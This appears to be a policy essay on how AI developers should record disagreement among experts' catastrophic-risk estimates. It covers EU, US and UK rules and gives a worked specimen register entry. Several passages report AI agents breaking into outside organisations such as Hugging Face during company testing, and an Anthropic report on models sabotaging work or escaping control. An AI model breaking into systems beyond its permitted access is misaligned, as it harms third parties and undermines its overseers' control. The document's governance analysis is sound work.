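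Under Measure 7.3, the report includes the risk estimates, a justification for them, the results of the company's risk modelling and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The measure explicitly requires explanations of uncertainties and assumptions only about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The Code requires more when a developer forecasts when it will reach the next risk tier. Under Measure 1.1, the developer can give a time range or probability distribution, but must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

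Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports from independent outside evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. Attaching a report does not imply that the developer endorses it, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings. The developer can therefore pass on a conclusion it rejects without negotiating a joint text, much as it could in a register that records separate estimates.

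However, the measure covers people who test models or review security. Elsewhere, the Code lists expert interviews and panels as possible ways to gather background information, but no measure requires a company to attach what those experts wrote. If A belonged to such a panel, the company could send the AI Office a pooled estimate without A's reasons.

None of the Code's measures or appendices requires a developer to report the spread of its experts' estimates. The closest passage, in the glossary, suggests reporting "inter-annotator agreement", the extent to which people who label a model's outputs give the same labels. A developer could follow this suggestion by reporting how much its labellers agree on whether an answer is harmful, and still omit a thousandfold difference between its experts' estimates of a catastrophic risk.

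### Enforcement since August 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request.

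The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke into outside organisations during testing by OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the Commission asked in a second round of questions how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies have replied. The Commission has not found either in breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

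The Act exempts research, testing and development, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers the incidents. As 黃 notes, the exemption may not protect the companies if the Commission treats the incidents as failures of risk assessment. In that case, investigators will care about what each company believed beforehand.

A register that records each expert's estimate separately makes the question about changed assessments much easier to answer. If a pooled figure rose from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,000 after an incident, every expert might have become somewhat more worried, or one sceptic might have become much more worried. The company might also have changed the panel or the formula. Someone who has the separate estimates from before and after the incident can tell which happened.

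### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so it could cover the $10 billion attack in the five-expert case.

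SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", so the experts' disagreement can affect whether a hazard falls under the law. Expert A would say that a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion attack is plainly material, while Expert E might say that a 1 in 100,000 chance is not. A company that recorded only the lowest estimate could use that estimate to justify leaving the hazard out of its published summary.

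New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble the Californian law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Neither state prescribes a format for probabilities or requires developers to publish disagreements between experts.

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates that the companies have since agreed:

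| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A staff team that watches over the safety of its models, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public schedule for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

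If a company keeps only one pooled figure in its risk register, an auditor can confirm that someone approved the figure and reviewed it on time. The auditor would need the experts' original answers to check whether the figure fairly represents their views.

### What developers publish

The best-known company frameworks classify models by capability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and earlier alert thresholds for detecting when a model is approaching one. A developer can apply either framework without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

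AI companies have acted on possible harms without publishing a number for how likely they are. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions were similar to what a worst-case rule would recommend, but outsiders could not tell how likely the companies' experts thought the harm was, or whether those experts agreed.

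Anthropic went further in October 2025 with a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work or escape its control. The company rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. That phrase would fit the estimates of D and E, and perhaps those of all five experts, so readers could not tell from it whether a release met a criterion of 1 in 2,000.

Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one by an internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments and one by METR, the outside evaluation group. Both accepted the overall rating but criticised some of the reasoning and evidence. This recorded dissent shows that a developer can publish criticism of its own risk assessment. But the disagreement was about the argument, and readers still had only one verbal rating. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports regularly.

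Some frameworks also let a developer adjust its requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Officials call these provisions marginal-risk clauses. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

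Using marginal risk also changes what the experts estimate. If a rival's model already offers attackers the same help, A could still put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 but estimate that the company's own release adds only 1 in 10,000. Entering A's second figure next to the other experts' original estimates would make the panel look far less worried than it was, so the register entry has to state which risk each expert estimated.

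### Foreseeable harm and the cost of prevention

After an attack, victims might sue the developer for negligence. In general, they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused their loss. Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to advanced AI, and a criminal's decision to misuse a model would complicate causation. Older cases still give some idea of how a court might treat a small and disputed probability.

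In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and Britain's House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent, because a reasonable person could disregard so small a risk. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1966), a ship's engineers let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held the ship's operators liable, because a competent engineer would have known about the very small risk of fire and could have avoided the spill at no cost.

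An attack in the five-expert case would probably count as foreseeable under any of the estimates, since the company had a panel discuss that exact scenario. It would be harder to decide whether the probability justified the price of the mitigation. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, which is nearly the same as the break-even test. Refusing a $15 million mitigation looks negligent under the linear pool but reasonable under the median.

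Courts seldom ask juries to do this arithmetic, and the company's pooling rule would not bind a court. The victims' lawyers would call experts who agree with A, and the company would call experts who agree with E. A pooled figure in the register would help the company only if it had chosen the formula before it knew the result and could explain why.

English medical law has more developed rules on expert disagreement. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject the supporting opinion if it has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. Nobody knows whether a court would treat an AI developer in the same way. If it did, a company that had relied on D and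 E would need their reasons as well as their numbers, because a judge can't check the reasoning behind an estimate of "1 in 100,000" from the number alone.

The Code could influence what courts consider reasonable, even outside Europe. CSET describes it as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate the norms shaping global expectations. A developer that records one pooled figure could defend itself by pointing out that the Code allows this. But American judges have long held that a whole industry can be careless, so following common practice is evidence of reasonable care and not a complete defence.

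### Misleading statements

The way a company describes a disagreement can also put it at legal risk. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The company in the five-expert case might announce that "our experts put the risk at about 1 in 2,500". That figure is the result of the logarithmic pool, but none of the experts gave it and three put the risk higher. It would be much safer to say "We combined five estimates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100".

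The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, and decided that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. The Court added that a company need not mention every doubt. For example, if six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, leaving out that doubt would not make the company's favourable opinion misleading.

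The ruling applies to a particular kind of investor document, but the comparison is useful. The company chose A as a credible expert, with the same standing as the other four, and A's estimate makes up most of the linear pool. Leaving A out therefore seems harder to defend than leaving out the junior lawyer. It would be easier to defend if A's estimate rested on an obvious arithmetical mistake.

In Europe, AI Office officials who want to know about expert disagreement will have to ask for it specifically, because a pooled figure may be a complete answer to a request for the company's estimate of a risk. If the office asks for all the estimates that informed a decision, a company that supplies only the pooled figure has answered incompletely and could be fined.

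### Who can show that the company ignored a warning

After an attack, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had warned the company and how its managers responded. The three ways of recording the estimates also give people inside the company different opportunities to avoid blame or influence the result.

| Register entry | Can it show that the company ignored a warning? | How can choosing the experts change it? | Who can hide behind uncertainty? |
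|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled number | No | Adding or replacing experts can move it, and the entry won't show this | The risk owner, who can attribute the figure to a formula |
| Range | Partly, because it shows that someone said 1 in 100 | Only by leaving out the people at either end or adding someone more extreme | An executive, who can cite whichever end suits the decision |
| Named estimates with reasons | Yes, if it also gives the decision-maker's reply | In the same ways, but readers can see who is on the panel | An executive who says that the experts disagreed and gives no further reason |

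A pooled number is the weakest evidence because many different panels could have produced it. A linear pool of 1 in 400 could come from the five experts in the example, or from five people who all said 1 in 400, none of whom gave an unusually urgent warning. Expert A might still have emails that prove what happened, but the outcome would then depend on what A had saved and whether A was willing to come forward.

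A range at least shows that the company knew about a high estimate. Its managers could still claim that 1 in 100 was a theoretical upper limit that nobody believed.

Named estimates don't guarantee accountability either. An executive who refused the mitigation could say that experts differed by a factor of a thousand and nobody could have known who was right. This is true, but it would excuse any decision. It stops being an excuse if the executive has to write down why A's argument was unconvincing, because others can then judge those reasons against what the company knew at the time.

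The Code supports this in a general way. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management so they can show them to the AI Office. The Code's suggested division of responsibilities also bars the senior manager who monitors risk from running research or product development. That would have separated the two roles that NASA's managers combined in the shuttle programme. But the Code leaves companies to decide whether rejecting one expert's estimate counts as a "key decision".

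### Choosing favourable experts

A company that wants a lower number may not need to put pressure on anybody. It can simply change the panel. Suppose it replaces A with a second expert who agrees with E:

| | Original panel | A replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Range | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

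All three pooled figures now meet the 1 in 2,000 criterion without the mitigation, and none of them justifies spending even $6 million on it. This could happen even if every member of the new panel is competent and sincere.

Adding experts is less effective. If the company kept A and added people who agreed with E, it would need two of them to bring the median within the criterion and 20 to bring the linear pool within it. The range would not change. People who want the mitigation can likewise add experts who agree with A. Under the logarithmic pool, adding four would be enough to justify the $15 million price.

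Recording each expert's estimate separately does not stop a company from shopping for experts who are likely to give the estimates it wants, because the register shows only the experts the company consulted. Readers can at least look up those experts' views and interests. To detect shopping, an auditor would also need to know who chose the panel, whom they approached, who declined and whether anyone left after giving an estimate. A company could make shopping harder by fixing the selection rule before it knows anyone's answer, or by letting its board's risk committee choose some of the panel members.

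Samwald and colleagues apply part of this idea to outside evaluators. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator using criteria such as expertise in the hazard. The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code has no equivalent rule for the experts who supply probabilities, even though replacing one of five experts could change whether a model meets the criterion.

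### The fear of creating evidence

Company lawyers have reason to prefer a vague register, because an entry that reads "A: 1 in 100" could become the most damaging evidence in a trial. The mock-juror experiments suggest that people may punish companies that calculated a risk and accepted it. A manager who expects this may ask experts to give their opinions by telephone or to leave out numbers.

A company could try to keep its risk estimates confidential by discussing them through lawyers, because American courts usually protect confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. That protection does not extend to the underlying facts. A register that engineers use to choose safeguards is mainly a business document, so it may not qualify. If the company restricted access to its estimates too tightly, the people who maintain the safeguards would not see them either.

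American courts generally don't let victims use a mitigation that a company adopted after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make their products safer. It doesn't cover a warning that someone recorded before the accident, although the same reasoning might seem to apply.

The Code takes a small step in this direction for incidents, since its preamble recognises that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also says that signatories should document relevant information in advance, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. A similar statement about dissenting estimates might make companies more willing to keep them, but a voluntary code would not bind a court.

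Leaving A's estimate out of the register is also risky, because the estimate will probably survive in emails, meeting notes and A's memory. If it emerges at trial, the company will have to explain both why it rejected the warning and why its official record omitted it. A company that recorded the warning and a serious reply would only have to explain the rejection, and could support its explanation with a document written before anyone knew about the attack.

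This argument is strongest for companies that make careful decisions. If managers had no good reason to reject A's view, a full record would hurt them, so they would have an incentive not to make one. Companies therefore seem unlikely to record dissent reliably if the law leaves the choice to them.

### Anonymity and the dismissals at OpenAI

Experts may also fear being identified in the record. A might give a lower figure, or decline to take part, if managers could see that A was holding up a release. The company could conceal who gave which answer, as researchers do in structured elicitation studies, but this would give experts little protection if the risk owner's manager held the key linking names to answers. A board committee or outside auditor could keep the key instead and release it only to a regulator or court.

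Anonymity works less well for small panels. If only one of five experts is a virologist, readers will know who made an argument about laboratory technique. Anonymity can also hide conflicts of interest, because readers can't check whether an expert who gave a low risk estimate owns shares in the company. The register could list each expert's relevant interests without a name, but that would make some experts even easier to identify.

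A dispute at OpenAI shows why experts might worry. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

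The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. The researchers' letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

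Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers addressed their letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation or said exactly what the researchers shared, and a company can have legitimate reasons to punish leaks even when the people involved work on safety. The case also does not concern a risk estimate that someone wanted to suppress. But whatever happened, if colleagues believe that a frank conversation with an outside evaluator can get them fired, some will give less alarming estimates, and no pooling rule can recover the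 information they withhold.

Existing protections against retaliation may not cover people who speak to outside evaluators. The Code treats not retaliating against staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but only when they give information about systemic risks to the authorities, and METR is a private non-profit. A separate measure forbids retaliation against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing their findings, but it does not mention employees who speak to them. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to federal authorities, California's attorney general or suitable people within the company. It doesn't clearly cover employees who speak to an outside evaluator, and outside experts on a panel are not employees.

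When the Code's chairs finished it in 2025, they called existing whistleblower protections limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel that would accept anonymous reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement. Through such a channel, A could tell the AI Office that a company's Model Report had left out an estimate of 1 in 100. The Office could then request the original answers, if the company had kept them.

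## Formats for recording disagreement, with a specimen entry

A company that keeps its experts' original answers still needs a format for recording them. Climate scientists and the British government both have standard ways of recording uncertain judgments, and the company could copy either. Their likelihood scales alone would hide most of the disagreement in the five-expert case, but some of the rules around those scales are worth borrowing.

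### The climate panel's guidance

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask IPCC authors to separate confidence from likelihood. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors choose a level from "very low" to "very high" after rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Likelihood is a probability, which authors can give in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". People can have very high confidence in a middling likelihood, such as the 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads.

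Authors must also write a traceable account, an explanation in the chapter itself of the evidence and agreement behind each finding. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), every key finding needs one, including those that give a likelihood.

The lowest band on the likelihood scale, "exceptionally unlikely", means 0–1%. All five experts' estimates fall within it, so a register that used only this phrase would show no disagreement. A strict reading of the guidance would not allow the phrase here, because authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report "limited evidence, low agreement" instead. That tells readers the experts disagree, but not whether their estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand, and it can't be compared with an acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000.

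The advice on procedure is more useful to a developer. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussion. They also want authors to decide early which topics need a range of views and which need a collective finding, and to agree on a fair process before a dispute arises. But they don't ask authors to publish their individual assessments, so readers may never see a dissenter's number.

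Critics have found problems with how authors use the scales. Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the qualifiers in the physical-science part of the panel's fifth report and called their tone "remarkably conservative". Confidence averaged medium, and likelihood averaged only "likely" or its opposite, "unlikely". The study attributes this partly to the guidance, and also to the complexity of the research and political pressure. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales for evidence and agreement, for confidence, and for likelihood remained unclear.

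Helgeson and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of how confidence relates to likelihood. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* replies that the panel could not apply the model coherently and that the results might mislead readers. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by recording evidence and probabilities in separate fields and never merging them into one rating.

### The UK National Risk Register

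The British government published the latest edition of its *National Risk Register* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, on 14 July. It contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each, the register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood score is the chance that this scenario will occur within five years, or within two years for malicious threats, because these change faster.

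| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

An AI-assisted attack is malicious, so the experts' three-year estimates need converting to two years. If the risk is constant over time, A's estimate becomes about 0.67%, which scores 2. The other four estimates score 1, although B's is a hundred times E's. The lowest band has no lower limit, so the scale can't show how far below 0.2% an estimate lies.

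The register can show some uncertainty. In the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each score has a confidence rating, and lines extend from the dot that marks a risk's position on the matrix. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, is based on a similar method and uses arrows for these lines. An arrow that crosses one band boundary means moderate confidence, and one that crosses two means low confidence. In the five-expert case, an arrow from score 1 to A's score of 2 would cross only one boundary, so a reader could mistake a thousandfold disagreement for moderate confidence.

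Departments own the scores and outside experts challenge them. Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) encourages risk owners to work with experts on each scenario, and has independent review groups examine the most cross-cutting risks. The 2026 guide says that panels from industry, charities, universities and local organisations help prevent groupthink. The experts' tasks listed in the 2025 edition include identifying areas of uncertainty and helping resolve inconsistent impact scores, but not recording dissent. If A challenged a score of 1 and lost, the published matrix would still show a 1.

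Some AI hazards don't appear on the matrix. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term challenge, and assesses such risks by a separate method. According to the 2025 edition, probabilistic assessments work less well for them. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The attack in the five-expert case would probably appear as a cyberattack, since under the guide risk owners must show how chronic risks such as AI worsen sudden events.

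### A template for AI developers

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code. The developer forecasts when its models will reach the next risk tier by giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates, followed by its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

A company could use the same layout for the probability of an attack. If the five experts counted equally, the percentiles would be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. These three numbers show the full spread, unlike the climate panel's words or the British scores. But one very uncertain person could have supplied the same three numbers.

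METR's template is strongest on keeping a record up to date. The developer revises its report on a model after certain events:

- The model gains new abilities or tools.
- People start using it in a different way.
- It, or a similar model, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Something undermines the tests behind the assessment.
- Any other input to the decision that the risk was acceptable changes.

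For its most capable models, the developer also issues an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update has a version number and a log that dates every change.

### The specimen entry

Everything in the following entry is invented. It treats the attack in the five-expert case as a cyberattack on payment networks and splits each estimate into two steps. In step 1, attackers get past the model's safeguards and use the model in a serious attack on a payment network. In step 2, that attack causes at least $10 billion in harm.

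| Expert | Background and interests | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ran emergency response for banks and now sells that service | 20% | 5% | 1 in 100 | Networks share suppliers, so a failure would spread |
| B | University researcher; the company funded an earlier project | 5% | 2% | 1 in 1,000 | Most criminals need payment networks to work |
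| C | Safety engineer at the company; owns shares in it | 2% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | The safeguards are good, but the networks are fragile |
| D | Models disasters for insurers; declares no interests | 5% | 0.2% | 1 in 10,000 | Past outages cost far less than $10 billion |
| E | Runs security at a payment network, which wants to look safe | 2% | 0.05% | 1 in 100,000 | Backup systems restored payments within nine hours in two drills |

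| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone uses the company's model to attack a payment network and causes at least $10 billion of losses. The attack counts only if the attackers needed the model for at least one step. |
| Period | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029, with existing safeguards only |
| Source of the disagreement | Mainly step 2, where estimates differ by a factor of 100. They differ by a factor of 10 on step 1. |
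| Range | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. These are the lowest and highest best guesses, and no expert holds the whole range. |
| Pooled figure | 1 in 400, from a linear pool with equal weights. The company chose this rule before it asked for estimates. |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 600, for a mitigation that costs $15 million and removes 90% of the risk |
| Decision | Buy the mitigation and release the model. The pooled figure falls to 1 in 4,100, which meets the limit of 1 in 2,000. |
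| Decision-maker and date | The chief risk officer, who runs no research or product team, 18 January 2027 |
| Why the company overruled B, C, D and E on the price | They value the mitigation at $9 million or less. But neither drill tested several networks failing together, which is the danger A describes. |
| Why the company overruled A on the release | A puts the remaining risk at 1 in 1,000, above the limit. Both drills restored payments faster than A expected. A replies that staff knew the dates in advance. |
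| Evidence that would move each side | A would fall to 1 in 1,000 if an unannounced drill restored payments within a day. D and E would rise to 1 in 1,000 if it didn't. |
| Review | 1 July 2027, or earlier if the model gains new abilities, a similar attack nearly succeeds, an indicator is settled or any estimate changes tenfold |
| Change log | **1.0, 14 December 2026:** five estimates entered. **1.1, 11 January 2027:** B moved from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000 after the panel agreed what counts as using the model. **1.2, 18 January 2027:** supplier raised its price from $6 million to $15 million; decision made. |

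The last field lists indicators, which are events that may or may not happen by the end of 2027. Each expert gives each event a probability in advance.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company confirms that attackers used its model against a payment firm, however small the damage | 60% | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Payments stay down for more than a day in an unannounced drill | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

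### Scoring the experts on the indicators

The experts' estimates for the attack differ by a factor of a thousand, but their estimates for the indicators differ much less and can be tested within a year. If neither indicator event happens, the result will favour E over A by about six to one. It would take centuries without a $10 billion attack to provide evidence that strong.

The company can then use Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the experts who expected what happened, as in the earlier warning-sign example. The next table assumes that the experts treat the two indicators as independent and that they don't revise their estimates of the attack itself.

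| Result by the end of 2027 | New linear pool | Value of the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both events happen | 1 in 170 | $54 million |
| Only the confirmed misuse | 1 in 370 | $24 million |
| Only the long outage in the drill | 1 in 390 | $23 million |
| Neither | 1 in 1,100 | $8 million |

The mitigation was worth $21.8 million before the results, so one event without the other would hardly change its value. If neither happened, it would be worth less than its $15 million price. The company could not get its money back, but it would have a reason not to buy the same protection for its next model.

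These weights need caution because if neither event happened, two results, one of which might be luck, would cut A's weight from 20% to about 6%. It would be safer to keep scores across many entries and several years before changing anyone's weight much. Someone who forecasts small intrusions and drills well also may not forecast disasters well.

### What each field prevents

Defining the event and period exactly keeps the experts from answering different questions. It also makes it harder for the company to argue after an attack that the attack doesn't count. Without the change log, readers might think pressure from managers had lowered B's estimate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, when the panel had only settled a definition.

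B and C both estimate 1 in 1,000, but splitting their estimates into steps shows that C relies much more on the safeguards. If tests showed that the probability of step 1 was 20%, as A estimated, C's total would rise to 1 in 100 and B's only to 1 in 250. Because the entry names the source of the disagreement, the company also knows to spend its research money on how payment networks recover.

Listing everyone's interests lets readers look for bias in both directions. Expert A might gain business from alarm about attacks, while E's employer would prefer customers to feel safe. Neither interest makes the expert wrong, but a reader who learned of only one would get a distorted picture.

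The note beside the range prevents readers from mistaking it for a panel consensus. The note beside the pooled figure makes it harder for the company to try several formulas and keep the most convenient one. With the logarithmic pool, for example, the model would have met the limit without the mitigation. The break-even probability shows which disagreements matter to the purchase. D's and E's estimates differ tenfold, but both are so far below 1 in 600 that the company can decide without resolving the difference.

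Recording the reasons for overruling experts prevents an executive from saying later that nobody could have known who was right. The entry includes A's reply because it shows a weakness in the drills that the company's own explanation leaves out. The evidence that would change each side's view, the indicators and the review date give the company a reason to reopen the question rather than leave it unexamined for years.

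### When time is short

A company in a hurry should keep the information that nobody can reconstruct later. Anyone can recalculate the range, the pooled figure and the break-even probability from the estimates, the price and the size of the harm. But people's memories of what they believed are unreliable once they know what happened. A short version of the entry could read:

> The risk is a cyberattack on payment networks that uses our model and causes at least $10 billion of losses in 2027–2029. Expert A puts the probability at 1 in 100, reasoning that failures would spread. B and C put it at 1 in 1,000, and D at 1 in 10,000. E puts it at 1 in 100,000, reasoning that backups work. The chief risk officer bought the $15 million mitigation and approved release on 18 January 2027, relying on two drills. A objects that staff knew the dates of the drills. The entry is due for review on 1 July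 2027.

When there is more time, the first thing to restore is a reason for each of the other three estimates. The indicators can also be added later, provided the experts give their probabilities before anyone knows the results.

### The costs of a full entry

The most obvious drawback of the full form is the effort it takes. If each of five experts spent two hours on every entry, a register as long as the UK's would take 950 hours, about half a working year for one person. Only entries with credible estimates on both sides of the acceptance criterion or the break-even probability need the full form.

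Confidentiality is harder to manage, because attackers could learn from A's reasons where payment networks are weak. The British government keeps its full assessment classified, and in the 2025 edition it merged some sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. This protects secrets but can mislead readers, because a risk that scores 4 and another that scores 2 would be plotted together at 3, which means a 1% to 5% chance, even though the first alone has a chance of at least 5%. A company that shares a summary with outsiders would do better to withhold the sensitive reasons and leave the numbers unchanged.

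Separate estimates can also create false precision, since 0.05% looks like a measurement. The specimen uses only figures that begin with 1, 2 or 5 for the two steps, to remind readers that these are rough judgments. The company should round the reweighted pools just as coarsely.

The specimen is also several hundred words long, and a register with 95 such entries would be as long as a short novel. Few executives would read it, so recording warnings there would do little good. NIST's arrangement of a short register with a longer record behind each entry would help, provided the short version mentions the disagreement. The likelihood field could contain "1 in 400 (five estimates, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100; A objects to release)", with a link to the rest.
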